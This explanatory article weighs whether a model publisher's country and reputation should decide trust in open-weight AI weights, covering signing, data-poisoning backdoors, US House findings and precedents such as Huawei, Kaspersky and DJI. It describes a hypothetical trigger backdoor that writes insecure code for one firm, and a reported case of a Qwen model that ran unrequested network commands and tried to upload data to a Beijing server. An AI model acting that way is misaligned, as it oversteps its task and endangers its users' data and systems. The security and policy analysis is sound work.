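# Whether a publisher's nationality and reputation should determine trust in open AI model weights

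## What a publisher's name tells you about a downloaded model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Its publisher is the organisation that trained it and released the weights. Some publishers of the most widely used models are Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai), some are American (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia), and a few are based elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) cites Hugging Face's own figure of 41% for the Chinese share in the year to October 2026.

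Everyone who uses a downloaded model has to decide whether to trust a file that somebody else made, and many people decide by looking at who made it. People disagree about whether the publisher's nationality and reputation are good grounds for that decision, because there is not yet a way to confirm that the publisher put nothing harmful in the model, even though anyone can confirm that the model came from that publisher.

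### Weights and where they run

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and every connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples during training, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. For a leading model this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files full of numbers. A small model has around a billion weights and fits on a phone, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion and needs very powerful machines.

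People commonly use a model either through a hosted app or by running it locally. With a hosted app, the user types into a website or phone app, and a company's computers process the text and return an answer. To run a model locally, the user downloads its files and does all the computing on a machine they own or rent, so the publisher doesn't need to see any prompts. The operator of a hosted app can also switch to a different model without telling anyone, but the publisher of a downloaded model can't replace the user's copy.

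Bengio and colleagues point out that a publisher cannot recall released weights or make sure that users install a corrected version. Other people also make derivative models by further training, merging or compressing the weights, and these models can inherit the original's flaws.

### Why nobody can simply read the file

Programmers write source code so that other programmers can read it. If a payment program contains a line that skips the security check for one named customer, a careful reviewer can find that line and see what it does. A model's weights contain no lines that a reviewer could read this way. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that code has a clear link to what the program does, while a model's weights have no comparable link to its behavior. The numbers a model computes while running are also hard to interpret. For several years, the tools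 for interpreting them produced outputs that were themselves complicated. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns these numbers into text.

Auditors can now learn something about a model's hidden behavior from its weights in some cases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for examining a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular purpose, that may misbehave when a secret phrase appears. Without running the suspect model, the method often ranks one of the phrase's tokens (the word fragments that models process) first among the 49,152 in the vocabulary. But it requires the base model from which the fine-tuning started, and the auditor must trust that base model. The method therefore helps someone who has downloaded a stranger's derivative of a well-known model, but it helps much less when the doubt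 is about the company that trained the base model.

### What hashes and signatures prove

Cryptography settles whether the file on the user's disk is the one the publisher released. The main tool is the hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one weight out of a billion produces an entirely different string, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same string.

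Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, sets out how to use hashes to sign a model:

1. The publisher computes a hash for each file in the release, including the weights and the configuration files.
2. It puts all the hashes in one list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key, or with a short-lived certificate that vouches for its identity.
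4. The user downloads everything and checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to the publisher.
5. The user computes the hashes again from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, the check fails.

Signing a model and verifying the signature each take one command in the free software that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces. Nvidia has signed every model in its own catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, noting that model-sharing sites did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended in training. An attacker can alter a popular model and offer it on a site that looks like the real one. Comparing hashes exposes the fake, but only if the user does it.

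A valid signature guarantees only that the model is the one "the Producer intended to release," in the coalition's words, even if the producer intended to release something harmful. It also doesn't cover changes made before signing, so an insider who alters the weights after training but before signing gets a valid signature on the altered version. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and Sharif notes in a draft technical standard that signatures on model files do not cover where the training data came from.

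A publisher can add signed claims about its training data or test scores. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that it is true. In the coalition's scheme, the user first decides whether to trust the claimant's identity, and withdraws that trust if a claim turns out to be false. The user therefore still relies on the publisher's name. Most publishers do not even make such claims. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's metadata.

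A model is authentic if it came unchanged from the publisher whose name is on it. It is trustworthy if it does what its users have been led to expect and nothing harmful beyond that. People who work on signing sometimes confuse the two. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing standard, has written that the standard lets organisations verify a model's "trustworthiness," though it only lets them verify authenticity.

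### A correctly signed model that does harm

An implanted behavior is one that someone deliberately trained or edited into a model and did not disclose. It stays hidden until a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, activates it. Security researchers usually call the combination of behavior and trigger a backdoor.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and an engineer there slips a few hundred extra examples into the training data. In each one, the request mentions a particular payments firm, and the sample answer leaves out the check that stops one customer from reading another's records. The other examples are sound, so the model writes sound code for almost everybody. Unaware of the added examples, the company hashes the files, signs the manifest and publishes the model.

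A contractor working for the payments firm downloads the model. The signature is valid and every hash matches. The contractor runs a standard set of security tests, none of which mentions the firm, and the model passes. When the contractor starts using the model for the firm's work, the firm's name appears in the prompt and the model writes code with a security flaw.

Every step of the verification worked correctly. The engineer's examples had shaped the weights before anyone computed a hash, so the hash correctly identified a harmful file. A tester might have caught the problem by typing the firm's name, but would have had to guess that input.

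### Four possible culprits

In that story an employee was to blame, but the same weights could have come about in other ways. Zingg and colleagues sort attackers by how much access they have, and three of their types matter here. (Their remaining type is a user who attacks a finished model through its inputs.)

An outside data poisoner has no access to the publisher. They post text on public websites or forums and hope it ends up in somebody's training data. They control only a tiny fraction of that data, but a few poisoned documents are often enough to affect a model. Publishers in every country train on text from the public web, so a user can learn little about this danger from the publisher's nationality.

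A malicious insider works for the publisher and has access to the data, the training code or the weights. The rest of the organisation is honest, so the insider has to get past its code reviews, data audits and tests before release.

The publishing organisation itself may be the culprit, in which case internal controls are no obstacle because the people who run them are part of the plan. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a developer that builds an AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) to secretly send it users' data.

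Their scheme does not list a government acting through the publisher as a separate type. Technically, it hardly needs to, because a state can get the organisation's access by pressuring its management, or an insider's access by recruiting an engineer. It merits separate treatment here because it is the case where the publisher's country matters most directly. Governments have legal powers and informal leverage over companies on their own soil that they mostly lack elsewhere. Meinhardt and colleagues expect past cases involving Chinese technology, such as that of the equipment maker Hikvision, to keep fuelling speculation that Beijing could compel AI developers to assist it.

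Someone who finds an implanted behavior may still not know which of the four put it there. Zingg and colleagues observe that even a backdoor in the publisher's own training data is hard to attribute to the publisher, because someone else may have poisoned the data before the publisher collected it.

### Three worries that public debate mixes

When politicians or companies object to foreign models, they may have any of three quite different things in mind.

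One concern is that user data will end up on a foreign server. Hosted apps do work this way. Someone who uses DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own app typically sends their text to that company, and it may travel to China, where the government might obtain it by legal or other means. Running the weights locally, or with a cloud company that the user trusts, removes most of this risk because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection.

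The software around a model can send data over a network, and when the model runs as an agent, it can issue commands for that software to carry out. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere, which sells competing models, published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* about Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model instead ran commands that inspected the machine's network settings, then issued one to upload a short placeholder string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The test machine had no route to the internet, so nothing left it. This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and running the same prompt again produced an ordinary detection rule.

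Cohere could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought it was more likely left over. There would be little reason to steal a placeholder string, which fits their view. Alibaba had not commented by the next day, when KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reported more than three million downloads of the model. Whatever the cause, giving a local model tools and an open internet connection removes some of the protection of running it locally.

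Another worry is political bias. Chinese content rules shape a model from the collection of its training data through to fine-tuning, so the downloaded weights contain the bias. But users can detect most of it by asking about sensitive subjects, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that various investigations have found the censorship fairly easy to remove.

The last worry is hidden triggered behavior, which is implanted in a model and doesn't show until its trigger appears. It is hard to guard against because neither running the model locally nor checking its signature protects against it, and it is the main concern in what follows. As of December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified evidence of a deliberate backdoor in any advanced AI system.

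In October 2026, Luria, of the security company Hirundo, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app when the request was for a US defense contractor than when it was for a Chinese one. When the customer was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, the chance that an app exposed each user's private data to all the others rose by 28%. This is hard to classify as either bias or a backdoor, because it looks like a backdoor trigger but there is no evidence that anybody put it there on purpose. The gaps disappeared when Hirundo removed the model's political training, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they were a side effect of that training. Hirundo sells this kind of repair, so it has an interest in the result. The contractor faces the same risk from a hackable app whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

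### The competing answers

Giving up open weights altogether would avoid the problem, but many companies oppose doing so. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, arguing that such models are essential to US leadership. The other proposals are ways of deciding which models to trust. A country-of-origin rule restricts a model because of where its publisher is based or who controls it. Supporters of testing would examine every model regardless of its maker and regulate the uses where a failure would do the most damage. Some users rely on release history, meaning a publisher's earlier models and what people later found in them. Advocates of fully open models want publishers to release the training data and code with the weights, so that outsiders can inspect what went into the model. Attestation would replace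 the publisher's word with a checkable statement, from another party or a device, about how the model was made. A country that trusts none of these methods can build or control its own model, usually called a sovereign model.

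## The case for judging models by the publisher's country

Supporters of country-of-origin rules can make their case without having found a backdoor in any Chinese model. They reason from five premises:

1. Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services.
2. Customers can sue a domestic publisher, and police can search its offices. Neither is realistic with a publisher in China.
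3. A rival state would gain a great deal from a way into many systems at once.
4. Looking up where a publisher is based costs little, while inspecting weights is expensive and often inconclusive.
5. Removing a technology after it has spread costs far more than keeping it out at the start.

Most of these premises appear in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published in November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want Chinese models out of sensitive American systems. Fedasiuk (2026) starts from similar worries in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* but rejects a general ban. He is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and formerly advised the State Department on China.

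### The duty to assist Chinese intelligence

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Intelligence departments may require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant organisation or citizen, according to China Justice Observer, a site that summarises Chinese laws. Article 10, as read out in a Canadian parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca), covers intelligence work at home and abroad.

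The secrecy clause would bar an AI model's publisher from telling customers that it was acting on an order, so they would learn little from a denial.

Commentators disagree about how far the duty reaches. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and expected them to fall especially on the Chinese partners and co-workers of foreigners. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes further, treating cooperation as compulsory for all Chinese people everywhere. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended the law in the *Financial Times* against Western fears of party influence. In reply, The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) called the law's power "insidious and pervasive."

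How much Article 7 requires depends largely on the phrase "in accordance with the law," which can be read as limiting what an agency may demand. On a broader reading it limits very little, because other statutes impose similar duties. The National Security Law of 2015, for example, obliges citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to security, police and military bodies, according to China Justice Observer. Article 7 doesn't mention products or software, so whether "support" includes altering a model's weights is also open to interpretation. A hidden behavior that leaked a user's files would plainly serve intelligence work, but one that shut down a power station would be sabotage, which fits the wording less well. The exact wording may not matter much, however, if a company has no practical way to refuse.

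Critics reply that China is not unusual. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017), a briefing for businesses, described the law as partly an effort to catch up with structures that other countries built decades ago. Critics also argue that the duty isn't limited to Chinese publishers. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) warned that China's security laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China. A rule based only on the location of a publisher's headquarters misses those employees. The existence of a legal power to give orders also doesn't show that anyone has used it.

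### Whom customers can hold to account

In July 2026 the two chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models. They accepted that such models can be cheaper and more customisable (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). But they said these advantages do not lessen the concern about relying on companies under Chinese jurisdiction, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了*, 2026).

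When someone discovers that a behavior was planted in a model, one of the hardest problems is working out whether an outsider, an employee or the company itself did it. If the publisher is American, an American court can order it to hand over its training records and investigators can question its engineers, which would help. No American court has comparable power over a laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing.

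Domestic legal recourse is limited, though. Fedasiuk notes that no regulatory framework yet assigns liability to people who poison models or to the sites that distribute them. In July 2025 the security firm Pillar Security disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file, about 1.5 million of which were in common use. Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue. Common open-source licences also disclaim any warranty, so someone who downloads a free American model may have few grounds to sue.

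A penalty deters a company only if it expects to get caught. Suppose a court would impose a $1 billion fine, but investigators would find only one in a thousand implanted behaviors. The expected penalty is then $1 million, which may not deter a determined company. Recourse is most useful when someone is likely to notice the harm, so it helps less against a well-hidden trigger, which is designed to keep the harm from being noticed.

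### What a rival state would gain

One set of weights can end up in thousands of products, including those used by airlines, banks and hospitals that may never have dealt with the publisher. The chairmen write that a company adopting a model also brings in the influence of the people who trained it, and that these people increasingly "answer to Beijing."

The investigation shows how much ordinary business such models now handle. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and noted that major American companies use some of the same model families. The tenders show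 that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but they aren't evidence that anyone has altered them. A military that runs the same weights as everybody else also has its own reasons to want them sound.

This premise is in some tension with another of the chairmen's claims, that Beijing gives models away to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If that is the aim, one proven backdoor could ruin it, because foreign customers would have reason to abandon every Chinese publisher at once. A government might still accept the risk for an attack it meant to use only once, in a war. But then the motive would be strongest for a few military and infrastructure targets and much weaker for a food delivery app.

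### A cheap check in place of an expensive one

Fedasiuk stresses that models are hard to audit because they now often have tens of billions of weights. He cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights.

He also cites the security firm Protect AI, which found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because such scans mainly look for dangerous code packaged with a model rather than behavior trained into its weights.

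If inspection can't settle the matter, a purchasing officer might reasonably fall back on the publisher's country, which is easy to look up when the publisher is known. But the publisher isn't always known. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so an auditor could not have learned from their invoices that they used Chinese models.

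A country rule needs a reliable record of which model went into which product, and somebody has to build and check that record. The rule removes the work of examining the models it excludes, but the models it allows still need inspection and are as hard to inspect as before.

### The cost of acting late

The chairmen's main precedent is hardware. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment years after a House committee had warned about it, and the chairmen see the same delay with DJI's drones. They expect the problem to be worse with AI because a model can pass through several products under new names. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front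 end cost."

The committees' own evidence is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Unlike telecom equipment on a tower, model weights can be replaced without physical work. The delay argument is strongest for deeply embedded models and for derivatives whose users don't know what they are running.

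### What the House committees found

The committees opened their investigation in April 2026 by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Some of the developers they consulted may compete with the Chinese publishers. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive," so these cases aren't evidence of how common any practice is.

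The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the models' origin, data and training among the subjects of the inquiry, along with possible unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

| Finding | Some of the evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of the use is hard to track | DoorDash deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | How far any problem could spread |
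| Cost, customisation and performance drive adoption, and the US lacks a competitive alternative | The top American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones | Market dependence |
| Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models | Three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale | Copied technology |
| Beijing distributes open weights deliberately to increase dependence | State funds and subsidised computing support developers, and new licences make some large users negotiate terms | Market dependence |
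| Risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in behavior | Some models wrote less secure code on politically sensitive topics, and a Zhipu model can build complete cyberattacks | Hidden behavior and misuse |

Only the last finding bears directly on what a model might do to its own user, and only in part. The insecure code resembles what Luria reported about Qwen3-Coder, which nobody has shown to be intentional. The Zhipu evidence concerns attackers. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the Zhipu model's refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also point to breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Keeping DeepSeek out of the banks' own systems would not have stopped an attacker who had already downloaded it.

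The chairmen make 12 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny, these would bar models made in China from government systems and contractors' government work, with limited waivers, and from the riskiest operations in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered DeepSeek's technology off federal civilian systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The chairmen also want a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

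On competition, the chairmen also recommend giving American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and having agencies use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

### Fedasiuk's case against a general ban

Fedasiuk sorts the dangers into supply-chain poisoning, intelligence collection, help for malicious users and economic displacement. Implanted behavior falls under poisoning, which he introduces as a problem that "is not about China, but about AI as a technology." His argument from the National Intelligence Law mostly concerns data that users send to servers in China, and he acknowledges that most users of Chinese open weights run them locally.

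He thinks a ban would fail in practice. Dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and intermediaries can disguise where a request goes. A ban broad enough to work could also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services.

Instead, he would require AI services to disclose where they process user data. He would set minimum safety scores for models on American cloud platforms, which he expects would exclude many Chinese ones. Sites such as Hugging Face would have to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. His strictest country rule would forbid federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers in, or accessible to, adversary countries. A contractor running Qwen on its own isolated machine would not obviously break that rule.

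Fedasiuk acknowledges that his proposed labels would do nothing for customers who don't care, and that no certificate can guarantee a model has no backdoor.

### Which premises support which rule

For someone worried about implanted behavior, the value of excluding a foreign model depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the foreign model contains a harmful implanted behavior that somebody will use, *q* the same chance for the domestic alternative, *H* the harm if it happens, and *C* the extra cost of using the alternative. Exclusion is worthwhile when

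(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

The premises about legal duty, recourse and motive are all reasons to think that *p* is larger than *q*, though how much larger is a separate empirical question. Because models are hard to inspect, a buyer would rely on a rough estimate of *p* instead of examining the model. Delay affects *C*, which rises as a model becomes embedded.

The value of avoiding a foreign model depends on where it would be used. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 2,000. If an attack would cost a company $100 million, avoiding the foreign model is worth $50,000, well below the cost of switching. If an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion, avoiding it is worth $5 million. The same premises can therefore justify a rule for critical infrastructure but not for restaurant recommendations. The chairmen's proposed bar on using these models for high-risk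 functions fits this reasoning better than a general ban would.

The formula leaves out distillation and market dependence because neither is a reason to distrust a particular file. Copying an American model's answers may be unfair to its developer, but it doesn't make a hidden trigger more likely. Market dependence can arise even when a model is clean. Users can keep running the weights they already have, so dependence is mostly a worry about future versions, which a publisher could withhold or make expensive. Subsidies for American models would address dependence, and penalties for illicit copying would address distillation.

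The cost of exclusion is also disputed. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies across many sectors benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Chinese industry experts similarly warned that the DoorDash inquiry would mean higher costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest, but the chairmen also accept that American developers don't yet match Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

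## Country-of-origin rules for software and devices before generative AI

For years before Chinese AI models became popular, American officials were excluding telecom equipment, antivirus software, drones and cars because of who made them. They have not published technical proof in any of these cases that a maker tampered with its products for a foreign state. They justified the exclusions by what the products would let their makers do and which governments could give those makers orders.

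### Huawei and ZTE

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee finished an 11-month investigation of Huawei and ZTE, China's two largest makers of telecom equipment. The committee feared that Beijing could use their equipment to spy on or disrupt American networks. It concluded that neither company could be trusted to be free of foreign state influence and urged American operators to buy from other suppliers, according to the trade-press report *US committee warns operators not to trust ZTE and Huawei*. ZTE's David Dai Shu replied that this finding would apply to any company operating in China.

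The Washington Times (2012) wrote that, according to the committee's report, the companies' equipment secretly sent data back to China. But The Next Web (2012) objected that the public report contained no hard evidence of a security threat, and that any further details were in a classified appendix. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the accusation. In February 2020, American officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through the interfaces that carriers build for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials released no technical evidence.

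Congress took almost six years to turn the warning into a purchasing rule. A defence law of August 2018 barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE and, starting two years later, from contracting with firms that used it. A March 2020 law on private networks required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to keep a "Covered List" of risky equipment, bar the use of federal subsidies to buy it, and reimburse smaller carriers for removing it. In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale.

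Removing the equipment has been slow. The carriers' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion, enough for about 39.5% of approved costs, according to the FCC (2026). In December 2024 Congress authorised a $3.08 billion loan to fill the gap. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), carriers with two million customers or fewer had certified 53 of their 126 projects as finished by June 2026, a month after most carriers' deadline, and the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims. The carriers blamed the early lack of money, late deliveries, a shortage of workers and the weather. The FCC repaid the loan that September with money from a radio-spectrum auction. In its announcement, it credited the loan with supporting the programme's "completion," though most projects had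 still been open in June.

### Kaspersky and federal computers

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company, sells antivirus software, which needs deep access to a computer. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove it. The order, *BOD 17-01*, gave them 30 days to find Kaspersky products and 60 days to plan their removal, which was to begin after 90 days. It did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. In December Congress barred the whole federal government from using anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part."

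Jeanette Manfra of DHS gave Congress three reasons for concern about Kaspersky: some of its officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to compel its help, and antivirus software has privileged access to the machines it protects. Another witness said Russia's surveillance laws might give the state access even without the company's cooperation.

Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out in a lawsuit that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. A more specific allegation came in October 2017, when *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russian hackers had stolen secret files from the home computer of someone working for the National Security Agency, apparently after spotting the files through Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky answered that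 its program had picked up the files while detecting malware and that the company had then deleted them. The US government has not published evidence that settles which account is right.

Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, rejected the claim for a unanimous appeals court. He wrote that Congress "can do more than identify threats approaching at a distance" and need not wait for provable harm. He weighed the "not insignificant probability" of a compromise and the size of the possible damage against the burden on Kaspersky. This is close to comparing (*p* − *q*) × *H* with *C*, except that *C* is the supplier's cost rather than the buyer's. He also stressed that the ban covered only the government's own use of the software and that everyone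 else could still buy it.

The court asked whether Congress had a genuine protective purpose, and it left lawmakers wide latitude in choosing the means. It did not decide whether Kaspersky was dangerous, so the ruling isn't evidence against the company, but it does show how little proof the government needs to stop using a product.

### The 2019 order and the ban on private sales

To stop private customers from buying a product, the government needed a different legal tool. President Trump created one in May 2019 with Executive Order 13873. Under its text in the Federal Register (2019), the commerce secretary can block a transaction in information or communications technology if it meets two conditions:

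1. Somebody owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a "foreign adversary" designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology.
2. The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

The order defines a foreign adversary as a foreign government or person with a long-term pattern or serious instances of acting against American security. The Commerce Department's regulations list these adversaries, which in 2024 were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. A company meets the first condition if it is subject to the jurisdiction of one of them, even if it has done nothing wrong. The secretary can negotiate safeguards instead of imposing a ban.

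In June 2024, Kaspersky became the first company whose products Commerce banned under the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) notes that Kaspersky did not dispute its duty to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the device. Kaspersky's engineers could use an update to install malware or send a customer's files to Russia. They could also leave chosen customers exposed by withholding the updates that detect new viruses. This argument did not depend on how well the product caught viruses.

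Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and add technical safeguards. The bureau replied that employees in Russia would still have access and that the safeguards would not stop anyone from withholding updates. It kept its detailed answer in a confidential appendix because the answer contained business information.

The ban stopped new sales on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September. It also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky software, but exempted training, threat reports and purely informational advice. Kaspersky closed its American business. That September, some American customers found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself from their computers and installed a different product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had arranged this to keep its customers protected, but the switch also showed how much control an antivirus maker has over their computers.

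### Connected vehicles

The 2019 order also covers whole classes of products. In January 2025 Commerce used it for a rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that exchange data with outside networks. Officials worried that a Chinese or Russian supplier could collect data about drivers and roads, or take control of cars remotely. From model year 2027, the rule bars connectivity and automated-driving software with a sufficient link to either country. It also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling connected cars, even if they build them in America. Restrictions on connectivity hardware start in model year 2030.

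The US Commerce Department relied on what the technology could do and on suppliers' legal duties, and did not present a case of a Chinese carmaker sabotaging a car. Evidence of the capability came later, in 2025, when the Oslo transport operator Ruter tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that Yutong could remotely access the bus's systems for updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could have used this access to stop the bus, but Ruter did not report that it had ever done so.

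Few Chinese cars were on American roads when Commerce acted, so the main cost fell on carmakers that had to find new suppliers. No expense was comparable to the cost of removing Huawei's equipment.

The rule exempts open-source software, which it defines by the availability of human-readable source code, unless a company has modified that software for its own products without sharing the changes. It also exempts software from before 17 March 2026, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date.

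### DJI drones

DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker. Its drones film farms, building sites and power lines, and American officials fear that the footage and flight data could reach the Chinese government. DJI faces two separate restrictions, only one of which concerns the drones themselves.

The Pentagon has put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing bars the Defense Department from contracting with DJI, and from 2027 it will also restrict purchases through third parties (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). DJI sued, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a finding that the company received certain assistance from the Chinese government (*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, 2026).

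But the Pentagon had also found that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and it had blacked out its entire explanation in the public record. The judges wrote that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for that finding. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reports that they sent the issue back to the lower court, which may now examine the classified record. DJI remains on the list in the meantime, and the Pentagon gave additional reasons when it issued a new version in June. Even a full explanation would concern DJI's relations with the Chinese state, so it might be of little use in judging whether the company's drones are safe to fly.

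The other restriction began with a December 2024 law that required the FCC to add DJI and a smaller Chinese drone maker, Autel, to the Covered List within a year unless a national-security agency decided otherwise. DJI would therefore be listed even if nobody examined its drones. The company complains that the government never proved it was a threat, and DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026) supports that argument.

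In December 2025 the FCC went beyond those two companies and listed all foreign-made drones and their critical components. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials cited surveillance, data theft and supply-chain weaknesses, and mentioned the coming World Cup and Olympics. The FCC (2025) quotes the security determination behind the decision, under which drones "must be produced in the United States." A drone from an allied country fails this test just as a Chinese one does, so the general ban doesn't depend on any judgement about China.

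Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can still sell models that the FCC approved earlier, as Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC’s Covered List* (2026) explains. By July 2026 there were exceptions for toys and for drones with conditional approval from the Pentagon or DHS. Drones on a Pentagon-cleared list and drones that met a "Buy American" standard also had exceptions, which lasted until January 2027. DJI challenged its listing in a federal appeals court in February 2026.

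### Acronis and the 2018 law

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government exclude a supplier without first calling any country an adversary. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, describes the procedure:

1. Somebody inside or outside government refers a supplier or product to a council of federal agencies.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information and can recommend excluding the supplier from future purchases, removing its products from existing systems, or both.
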